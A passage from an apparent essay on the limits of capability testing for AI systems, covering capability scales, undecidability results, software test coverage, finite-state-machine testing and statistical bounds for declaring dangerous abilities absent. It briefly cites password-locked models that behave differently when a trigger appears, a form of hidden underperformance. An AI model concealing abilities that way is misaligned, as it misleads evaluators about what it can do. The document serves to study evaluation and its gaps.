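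When someone has written down all the rules, it is easy to make the inventory complete again. For the travel assistant, five rounds of applying the rules produce the full list of abilities. Nobody has such rules for a general-purpose model and the tools people connect to it, so a tester has to examine the combined system directly.

### Scales instead of lists

Another approach measures a system on a fixed set of scales instead of listing its abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

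Each scale starts at 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, and has no upper limit, although the scoring guides stop at "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 1,000 could answer a question at level 4. GPT-4o used the guides to assign levels to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human raters.

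To measure a model, the researchers give it the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. For each level, they leave out questions that demand more on some other scale. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences.

Questions and models are rated on the same scales, so one can compare them directly. Suppose a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. In the 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature*, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It correctly answered 90.5 percent of the questions on a school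 mathematics benchmark whose typical question demands 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3 percent on an olympiad benchmark with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's demand levels. One test of these estimates is to pick at random one question that the language model got right and one that it got wrong, and check whether the first received the higher estimate. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The estimates based on demand levels were right 84 percent of the time on questions from familiar tasks, 81 percent on tasks withheld from training and 75 percent on entire benchmarks withheld from training. A fine-tuned language model given the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but was right 79 percent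 of the time on withheld tasks.

This is a considerable advantage over a list, because the 18 numbers can be used to make predictions about tasks that nobody has listed. But at 75 percent, one pair in four is still in the wrong order, and that error rate is far too high to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The withheld benchmarks, like the others, also consisted of text questions with answers that a program could mark right or wrong, since the researchers excluded tasks that called for long answers or had several valid ones. We can therefore infer little from the results about, say, a week of laboratory planning.

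Zhou and colleagues describe their catalogue of scales as "not definitive" and expect to add to it. It covers navigation only partly and leaves out images and robotics. They count two capabilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a high level of one but not the other. On that criterion alone, addition and translation from Welsh would each need a scale, so they also require each capability to be general. How general is a matter of judgement, and they settled the finer divisions over several rounds of discussion.

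A tester could look for evidence of a missing scale by searching for two questions with exactly the same 18 demand levels, one that a model reliably answers and one that it reliably fails. Such a pair would mean that either the ratings were wrong or the scales had left something out. But a search that found no such pair would cover only the questions and models tested. Zhou and colleagues point out that their reasoning scales may not have separated models well before there were models trained to reason at length. A catalogue without those scales could have looked adequate until then and failed to measure the change.

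### Prompts as programs

A user can also give a language model a procedure to follow, and there are infinitely many possible procedures. Computer scientists study procedures using Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite set of rules and unlimited memory. A function is computable if some Turing machine calculates it. A system is computationally universal if it can run any Turing machine, given a suitable description of that machine.

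Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting alone can make a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, universal. They constructed one transformer, Γ, with the following property. For every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

Γ(π, x) = φ(x).

The prompt encodes a program for φ as a sequence of simple instructions, such as "move left" or "write 1". The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and records each step in its output, so that it can work out where it is in the calculation. The answers cannot all be stored in the transformer, because it has a fixed, finite size and there are infinitely many computable functions. They cannot all be in the prompt either, because the prompt is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs.

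Γ is a mathematical construction that nobody trained, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited steps. Two other results concern existing models. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each step depends only on the current state and symbol, so checking the model's responses in a small, finite set of cases was enough to verify the simulation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the external memory. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system. The model still needed an unlimited string of text to work through, with each new output added to the end.

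These experiments show that a finite test can sometimes establish an ability of unlimited breadth. Passing all 2,027 checks shows that the model can run any program, as long as it keeps responding the same way and has enough text to work with.

An exhaustive inventory of what an idealised universal system can compute under some prompt needs only one entry, "everything computable". But that entry is as uninformative as "produces text". It also stretches the idea of having an ability. On Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a prompt does not show that a model has an ability if the prompt itself supplies the ability, as a prompt containing the whole program does. A person who wants the model to break a cipher in this way must already know how to break it. Testers usually want to know what the system does under a given prompt.

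### Rice's theorem

No general procedure can answer that question for every prompt. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Undecidable means that no procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program.

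The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, making the prediction wrong.

Take the property "correctly adds every pair of whole numbers", and suppose that a procedure D could decide it for any program. Let M be any program and w any input to it. Now write a new program, R, that works as follows:

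1. It receives two numbers.
2. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
3. If M stops, it adds the two numbers and outputs the sum.

If M stops on w, R always adds correctly. If M never stops, R never reaches the third step, so it cannot add anything. Applying D to R would therefore determine whether M stops on w. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every M and w, so D cannot exist.

The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property if the addition program is replaced with one that has that property. If a program that never stops has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation instead. Because a universal transformer runs whatever program its prompt encodes, no procedure can decide for every prompt whether the transformer will add correctly when given that prompt.

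This theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, and programmers often produce them, for example to show that a program adds correctly. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete (that is, universal) AGI is undecidable. That is right if it means that no one method works for all such systems, but people sometimes wrongly infer that nobody can settle the matter for one particular system. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* found that leading models came close to specialised software at predicting whether programs in a standard collection would stop, though they were much worse at producing valid proofs.

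The theorem also does not cover a program's structure, as distinct from its behaviour. A procedure can easily check whether a program's text contains a certain instruction, but such checks can only occasionally replace testing an ability, because very different programs can behave the same way.

Many entries on an inventory of dangerous abilities also fall outside the theorem because they depend on facts about the world. Whether a model can help a novice build a weapon, for example, depends on the novice, the materials and how biology works. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies ways of checking the reasoning of language models, distinguishes such facts from formal properties of programs. A complete formal method can exist for a restricted class of questions, such as whether a given proof follows the rules of logic, but not for questions about an open-ended world, where checking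 has to rely on evidence.

### Finite memory and the cost of checking

The undecidability results depend on unlimited memory or steps, and real systems have neither. Schuurmans notes that a deterministic language model with bounded input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but an observer can decide this for a closed computer with finite memory. A computer with 10 bits of memory can be in 2^10 = 1,024 different states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in some state twice. Because the same state always leads to the same next state, it will loop forever. An observer can therefore decide whether it stops by watching for 1,024 steps. To find out whether it has some formally defined ability, the observer can run it on every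 possible input and mark the answers. A time limit makes this simpler, since any run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure.

For a real system with a fixed set of tools, a fixed input length and a formal test of success, the question is decidable in principle, but there can be far too many cases to check. A computer with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model that reads up to 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^20,480 possible inputs of the full length. A machine testing a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 by now.

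A method might avoid checking inputs one by one, for instance by analysing the model's weights, but complexity theory limits how well such methods can work in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several results of this kind. For feed-forward networks, a simple type in which information passes through once from input to output, deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds for every input is NP-hard. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others for which nobody has found one. For one simplified type of transformer, checking even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Testers who can see only a model's outputs are also limited in how much they can learn from a given number of queries.

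These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is quick for every network of a given type, but a particular network may still be easy to check because of its structure. The tester can also narrow the claim. A claim about 1,000 fixed prompts, run without randomness and with a fixed time limit, takes 1,000 runs to check. A planning agent's fixed vocabulary similarly limits how much there is to check.

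## What test coverage shows about software, and what it leaves out

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One of his examples was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^16, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that programmers should structure their programs in a way that makes proof possible.

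The remark is too strong for small cases. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay about it, points out that if a function accepts only finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. A tester can't try a calendar function on every possible date, but could try every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million of them, and so prove the function correct for that range. The result is a bounded claim whose task family is those dates.

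### Tests whose success would imply correctness

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, asked when a smaller set of tests could replace all of them. They studied test criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough, such as "run every line at least once". As Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, they wanted a criterion to have two properties:

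- It is reliable if all thorough test sets agree, so that a program that passes one of them passes them all.
- It is valid if, for every error in the program, some thorough test set reveals it.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a program that passes one thorough test set is correct. Suppose the program passed but contained an error. Validity implies that it would fail some other thorough set. Reliability implies that it would then have failed the set it passed, which is a contradiction.

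A criterion can easily have one property without the other. Suppose a program is right when the input is 0 and wrong when it is 7. The criterion "test only 0" is reliable, because it allows only one test set, but it isn't valid, because that set never reveals the error. The criterion "test any one number" is valid, because a tester could choose 7, but it isn't reliable, because a tester could also choose 0. The theorem is useful only if a tester can show that a criterion has both properties for the program in question.

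In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) proved that no procedure can generate, for every program, a finite set of tests that will expose any error in it. This can be shown by taking any program M and writing a second program that receives a positive whole number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 0 if M has stopped by then and n otherwise. The second program always finishes. It is supposed to output n every time, so it is correct exactly when M never stops. Running the tests generated by such a procedure would therefore determine whether M ever stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program.

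Testing can establish more if the tester knows that the program belongs to a limited set. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many inputs can establish whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. For each program in the set that isn't equivalent to the intended one, the tester can choose an input on which the two give different answers. If the program under test gives the intended answer on every chosen input, it must be equivalent to the intended program.

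### Coverage of a six-line program

Programmers rarely have such a set, so they usually settle for criteria that are easy to check. Coverage is the share of some predefined set of items that testing has exercised. The following program, for example, calculates the price of sending a parcel:

```
1  price = 5
2  if weight > 10:
3      price = price + 4
4  if express:
5      price = price * 2
6  return price
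```

Suppose the company charges €5, plus €4 if the parcel weighs more than 10 kg. Express delivery doubles the basic €5 but not the surcharge. The company refuses parcels over 30 kg.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests trigger. This program has two decisions with two outcomes each, so it has four branches. Path coverage is the share of complete routes from the first line to the last that the tests follow, and this program has four of those as well.

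| Parcel | Lines run | Program's price | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg, standard | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | €9 | €9 |
| 3 kg, express | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | €10 | €10 |
| 3 kg, standard | 1, 2, 4, 6 | €5 | €5 |
| 12 kg, express | 1 to 6 | €18 | €14 |

A tester who tries only a heavy standard parcel and a light express one runs every line and branch of the program and gets the right price both times, but misses that the program overcharges for heavy express parcels. A single test with a heavy express parcel also runs every line and finds the fault, though it covers only two of the four branches. A test set with higher coverage can therefore find fewer faults.

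Path coverage would have exposed this fault, because it requires all four tests. But a program with 30 independent decisions in a row has 2^30 paths, more than a billion, even though two tests can cover all 60 branches. Zhu and colleagues note that a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths.

Even tests that cover every path can miss an error. Suppose the programmer corrects the overcharge by doubling the price before adding the surcharge, so that all four tests give the right answer. The program will still quote €9 for a 35 kg parcel, which the company should refuse. That parcel takes the same path as a 12 kg one because the programmer never wrote a check for the 30 kg limit.

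Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests have run, so it cannot show that the programmer left out a case. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function that can return success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code that calls it handles only the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for success and the fatal error reach 100 percent coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the fault, but it looks redundant because it doesn't raise the percentage.

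A tester can instead measure coverage against a specification, a description of what the program should do. Someone working from the delivery company's rules would try a parcel over 30 kg. This helps find cases that the programmer forgot but the rules include, but not cases missing from both the program and the rules.

A coverage percentage can be hard to interpret because programs can contain lines that no input will ever reach, and Zhu and colleagues note that no general procedure can identify them all. A tester who has reached 97 percent may be unable to tell whether the remaining 3 percent needs more tests or can never run.

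### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Coverage could be good evidence that a program is correct, even though it isn't proof. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five Java systems with up to 724,000 lines of code. They randomly drew 31,000 test suites from the developers' own tests, in fixed sizes starting at three tests. They measured how well each suite finds faults by using mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails.

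Across the five systems, coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants detected. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. However, larger suites have higher coverage and also detect more mutants. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage.

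Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may indicate inadequate testing, but high coverage does not indicate good testing. They questioned the US aviation standard DO-178B, which requires a strict form of coverage for the most critical aircraft software, because it may raise costs without improving quality. However, their random suites seldom reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found a benefit. They also assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite failed to detect behaved like the original program, so they excluded up to 35 percent of a system's mutants, including any real faults that the existing tests could not reveal.

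Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reached a contrasting result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, presented at the same conference. They compared different projects instead of many suites for one project, because a developer usually has a single suite to judge. They found that statement coverage predicted the detection of mutants best, ahead of block, branch and path coverage.

Holmes and Gopinath later tried to resolve the conflict together. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers do not set out to write a fixed number of random tests. And because size and coverage are closely related, suites of equal size differ little in coverage, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else.

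Correlations are also hard to interpret when the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault. For one real fault, 23 of the 6,068 tests revealed it, so a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of those 23 about 91 percent of the time. When nearly every suite succeeds, even a perfect predictor cannot produce a high correlation. The maximum in this case was about 0.56, which counts as moderate on the usual scale.

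Chen and colleagues instead built suites for 231 real faults by adding tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. These suites found more faults on average than random suites of the same size, so coverage helps a tester choose what to try next. But coverage stops increasing early, and when the researchers cut suites down to the tests needed for full coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their power to detect faults. Suites cut down to the tests needed to detect all the mutants mostly kept that power. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) had studied 357 real faults and also found that detecting mutants was correlated with detecting real faults, independently of coverage. But mutants are made from existing code, so a suite could detect every mutant of the parcel program and still never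 try a parcel over 30 kg.

Bayes' rule can turn a passed test into a probability of correctness, but this requires a specification and an estimate of how likely each error is, which a coverage percentage doesn't provide. Stoelinga and Timmer, in *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, apply the rule to a drinks machine. If there is a 5 percent chance that the programmer got the response to a 20-cent coin wrong, and a wrong machine shows the error 40 percent of the time, two correct responses lower the chance of a programming error to about 1.9 percent. Stoelinga and Timmer also assume that errors occur independently, which they acknowledge is a strict assumption. They then calculate the total severity of the faults expected to remain. In their example, two successful runs reduce it only from 10 to about 9.2, because most of the machine's possible behaviour remains untested.

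Engineers who test a bridge can rely on continuity, since a bridge that holds at a few critical loads will behave similarly at loads in between. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that software tests can't be extrapolated this way, because a small change in input can cause entirely different behaviour. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, accepts this difference but replies that statistical methods can estimate, without assuming continuity, what fuzzing (automated testing with generated inputs) has missed.

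### Neuron coverage

Code coverage shows very little about a neural network, because the program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, and what the network has learned is in its weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, whose activity exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. In every network they examined, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100 percent of the code but activated no more than 34 percent of the neurons.

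Full neuron coverage is harder to reach than full code coverage, but it can also miss something the network lacks. Consider a network with two neurons that should output the distance of a number x from zero, up to a limit of 10. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two. Testing 3 and −3 activates each neuron once and gives the right answers, so neuron coverage is 100 percent. But the input 20 gives 20 instead of 10, because nothing in the network applies the limit.

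Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of neurons. In a network of 100 neurons, one input might activate the first 50 and another input the other 50. These two tests would give full coverage, but they would exercise only two of the 2^100 combinations of on and off neurons, some of which may be unreachable.

Experimental evidence also counts against using neuron coverage as a target. In the 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards certain outputs. A tester who tries to raise coverage may therefore end up with worse tests.

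### A finite test that catches every fault

For finite-state machines, another name for finite automata, a finite set of tests can provably catch every fault. Each input produces an output and may change the state, and both effects depend only on the current state and the input. A turnstile is a simple example:

| Current state | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Output: *unlock*. Next state: unlocked | Output: *blocked*. Next state: locked |
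| Unlocked | Output: *return coin*. Next state: unlocked | Output: *turn*. Next state: locked |

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 published the ideas behind what engineers now call the W-method. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow used it to check designs on paper against specifications in ordinary prose. Testers can also use it to check a finished machine against a specification like the table above. The specification must give a response to every input in every state, all its states must be reachable, and no two states may behave identically. The tester must be able to return the machine reliably to its initial state and must know an upper limit, m, on the machine's number of states.

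The turnstile's specification has n = 2 states. Suppose the tester knows that the real turnstile also has at most two. The method then works as follows:

1. Find a set of input sequences, W, that distinguishes every pair of states in the specification. Here one push is enough, because the output is *blocked* if the turnstile is locked and *turn* if it is unlocked.
2. Find a set of sequences, P, that reaches every state and then tries every input there. Starting from the locked state, these are the empty sequence, coin, push, coin–coin and coin–push.
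3. Add each sequence in W to the end of each sequence in P. This gives push, coin–push, push–push, coin–coin–push and coin–push–push. The first two are the beginnings of longer sequences, so three tests remain.
4. Reset the turnstile before each test and compare its outputs with the specification.

The correct outputs are:

- push, push: *blocked*, *blocked*
- coin, coin, push: *unlock*, *return coin*, *turn*
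- coin, push, push: *unlock*, *turn*, *blocked*

The final push in each test shows which state the turnstile was in. Suppose the turnstile fails to lock again after someone goes through. The sequence push, coin, coin, push uses every entry in the table once and produces four correct outputs, but it misses the fault because nothing checks the state after the last push. The sequence coin, push, push exposes the fault because the second push produces *turn* instead of *blocked*. Chow calls this fault a transfer error, as opposed to an operation error, in which the output itself is wrong. Branch coverage catches every operation error but can miss transfer errors.

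With two states, two inputs and four possible outputs, there are (2 × 4)^4 = 4,096 ways to fill in the table. The three tests rule out all but the correct one. Since a locked turnstile blocks a push and an unlocked one turns, any two-state machine that passes must have one state of each kind, and the tests then determine every output and next state. Eight inputs are therefore enough to prove that the machine has no errors, but only because it is limited to two states.

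Suppose instead that the turnstile has a hidden third state. It returns a second coin but counts it anyway, and then lets two people through. This turnstile passes all three tests. To catch this fault, the tester has to allow for one extra state by trying every input between the sequences in P and the final push. That gives six tests, including coin–coin–push–push, where the last push should be blocked but is not.

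If the machine may have several extra states, the tester has to insert every sequence of that many inputs, because a hidden state can imitate a known one until the right series of inputs reveals the difference. Chow proved that m − n inserted inputs are always enough. For the turnstile, allowing k extra states takes 3 × 2^k tests:

| Extra states allowed | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
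| 20 | 3,145,728 |
| 30 | 3,221,225,472 |

Each extra state generally multiplies the number of tests by about the number of possible inputs. Chow tried the method by hand on a graphics language with seven states and 18 inputs, which took about 400 tests. Allowing for five extra states would have multiplied that by 18^5, to around 750 million. For part of a process control system with five states and four inputs, 48 tests were enough to find a subtle error that tests with full branch coverage could have missed. In both cases, Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. Chow acknowledged that the maximum number of states is a human estimate, and the guarantee holds only if that estimate is not too low.

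### What happens without a limit on states

Without such a limit, no finite set of tests can provide the guarantee. The mathematician Edward Moore proved this in 1956 in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that gives the same results but behaves differently on some further input.

If the longest test after a reset has 50 inputs, a faulty turnstile could pass every test by counting the inputs since its last reset, behaving correctly for the first 50 and then letting everyone through. Extending the tests to 1,000 inputs would catch it, but not a similar turnstile that counts to 1,000. Counting higher takes more states, so an upper limit on the number of states would rule out turnstiles that count past some point.

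Moore's theorem does not make the counting turnstile likely. An engineer who has seen how the mechanism works may have excellent reasons to dismiss that possibility, but the test results alone cannot provide those reasons.

### The counterparts for a list of AI abilities

Coverage of an AI system's abilities is often measured against a list of task types, as test coverage is measured against code. An ability missing from the list cannot lower the coverage figure, just as the missing 30 kg rule could not lower coverage of the parcel program. Coverage could also be measured against the system's neurons, but activating a neuron does not show which tasks it can contribute to.

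The W-method requires a specification that gives the correct response to every input in every state, and nobody has one for a general-purpose model. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but an inventory covers what a model can do, including things the rules forbid. A tester can turn a negative entry in the inventory into a partial specification, such as "the model fails at every task in this family". The tester can judge each result against that specification, but cannot derive a complete set of tests from it because it defines no states.

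Resetting the system is less of a problem. A new session with a fixed model and no saved memory starts from the same point each time, and the tester can switch off the randomness in the model's choice of words. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the tester also has to erase them. If it can also change files or accounts on other people's computers, the tester may be unable to restore them.

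The limit on states causes the most trouble. A model with a bounded input length has such a limit, but it is astronomically high. If every token counts as an input and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of tests by about 100,000. Hidden states also occur in real models. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models change their behaviour when the password appears, much as the counting turnstile does at its fifty-first input. Even for much simpler systems such as logic circuits, a limit on size can leave far too many possibilities for black-box tests to rule out.

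The delivery robot is more like the turnstile. Its owner's vocabulary distinguishes 12 situations. Suppose the robot accepts five commands: go to one of the three rooms, pick up the parcel, or put it down. If its behaviour also depends on whether the battery is low, which the vocabulary leaves out, there are 24 states. Allowing for 12 unknown extra states would multiply the number of tests by about 5^12, or 244 million. The owner can avoid this increase only for conditions that someone has thought of. For example, adding the battery to the vocabulary and specifying how the robot should behave in all 24 states would just double the number of state–command pairs to check, from 60 to 120.

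## What repeated failure shows about one ability on the list

A system can have hidden states, so a tester who sees only its outputs can rarely prove that it will never do something. It is easier to estimate the most often the system could do it. If the system attempts a task many times and always fails, the failures put an upper limit on its success rate, provided that the attempts are independent and drawn from the conditions the claim covers.

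### The rule of three

The reasoning is the same as for the 300 correct sums, with failures in place of right answers. If the true success rate is p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the rate U at which an unbroken run of failures would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is close to 3/n when n is large. After 100 failures and no successes, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 2.95 percent, and after 1,000 failures that it is below 0.3 percent.

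This shortcut is called the rule of three. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, and doctors now use the rule for complications that no patient has had. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bound to trained software agents. A tester needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90 percent confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 5 percent of episodes.

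The table gives the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a given success rate with 95 percent confidence. Its last column applies when a tester examines 100 abilities and wants 95 percent confidence in all the results together.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials for one ability | Trials for each of 100 abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 757 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7,598 |
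| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 76,006 |

The number of trials needed depends mostly on the success rate in the claim. The delivery robot's owner wants to list only the changes that the robot can bring about at least 95 times in 100. Three failures in a row are enough to rule out a rate that high for one change, even after correcting for all 132 candidate changes.

Testers need to rule out much lower success rates for dangerous abilities, because a user who can recognise a success can keep trying. If the model's true success rate were just under the tester's upper limit, a user who made as many attempts as the tester would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So even if a model fails 30,000 times in testing, a user who makes 30,000 attempts could still succeed.

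### Testing a hundred abilities

If a tester examined 100 abilities that the model had at exactly the threshold rate, and each test had a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing an ability, the tester would wrongly clear five on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 99.4 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent among the 100 abilities, so each test may be wrong only 0.05 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 76,000 trials for each ability, or 7.6 million in total. The trials needed per ability grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of abilities, but the total soon becomes unmanageable. Testing all 75,287,520 ways of choosing five skills from 100 would take about 16 trillion trials.

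Whether the correction is necessary depends on the claim. A tester who will announce only that all 100 abilities are absent, and will announce nothing if any test fails to show absence, needs only 29,956 trials per ability. If the model had any of the abilities at the threshold rate, the test for that ability would prevent the announcement at least 95 percent of the time. But someone compiling an inventory needs the correction, because they use the results to decide which abilities to leave off, and any of the 100 could be left off by mistake.

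### Occasional successes and early stopping

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes, k. The tester initially assumes that the true rate is at least p₀, and rejects that assumption only if the probability of k or fewer successes at rate p₀ is low, for example at most 5 percent.

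This version of the test allows a few successes. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 100, the tester needs 299 trials with no successes, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. The tester has to choose one of these plans beforehand. Someone who runs 299 trials, sees a success and extends the test to 473 has had two chances to pass. For a model with a true success rate of 1 in 100, this raises the chance of a wrong conclusion from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, and extending again to 628 raises it to about 9.3 percent.

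Testers often stop early too. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) lists budget limits, interim results and a provider's withdrawal of the model as common reasons. It warns that tests designed for a fixed number of trials are invalid if the results influence when the tester stops.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore also offer a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every trial. It compares the threshold rate with a lower rate the tester would count as absence. For example, the tester might calculate how many times more likely the results are if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 than if it is 1 in 100. Each failure raises this ratio by about 0.9 percent, and each success divides it by ten. The tester declares the ability absent if the ratio reaches 20 and gives up if it falls below one tenth.

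With these limits, 332 straight failures are enough. A fixed plan needs 473 trials to give a model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 at least a 90 percent chance of passing. Such a model has about a 72 percent chance of failing 332 times in a row, which would save the tester 141 trials. If it succeeds once along the way, the tester needs 587 trials in total.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Sequential testing needs fewer trials than plans that allow for some successes, but it cannot go below the numbers in the table. At this confidence level, any valid test needs at least 299 straight failures to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and at least 29,956 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

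Tests of several abilities at once can use the Bonferroni correction or a less strict one named after Simes. Suppose two abilities are tested at an overall significance level of 5 percent, and the chance of seeing so few successes if the system succeeded at the threshold rate is 4 percent for one and 4.5 percent for the other. Under the Bonferroni correction, neither ability can be declared absent, because each chance would have to be 2.5 percent or less. Under Simes' method, the combined result is significant because both chances are under 5 percent, but the method in its original form shows only that at least one of the two abilities is absent.

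Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered. These results came from too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) found a similar gap in eight public test suites, most of which check whether a model produces harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in one of them, AdvBench, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 174. But a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time, and it would pass even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, 12 percent of the time.

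Kaur still sees some use in these suites. A model that gave harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 would have only a 0.5 percent chance of passing AdvBench, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But developers rarely publish enough data for this calculation. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour reported with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

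### Failure rates near one in a billion

Engineers ran into the same difficulty with aircraft software, which may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

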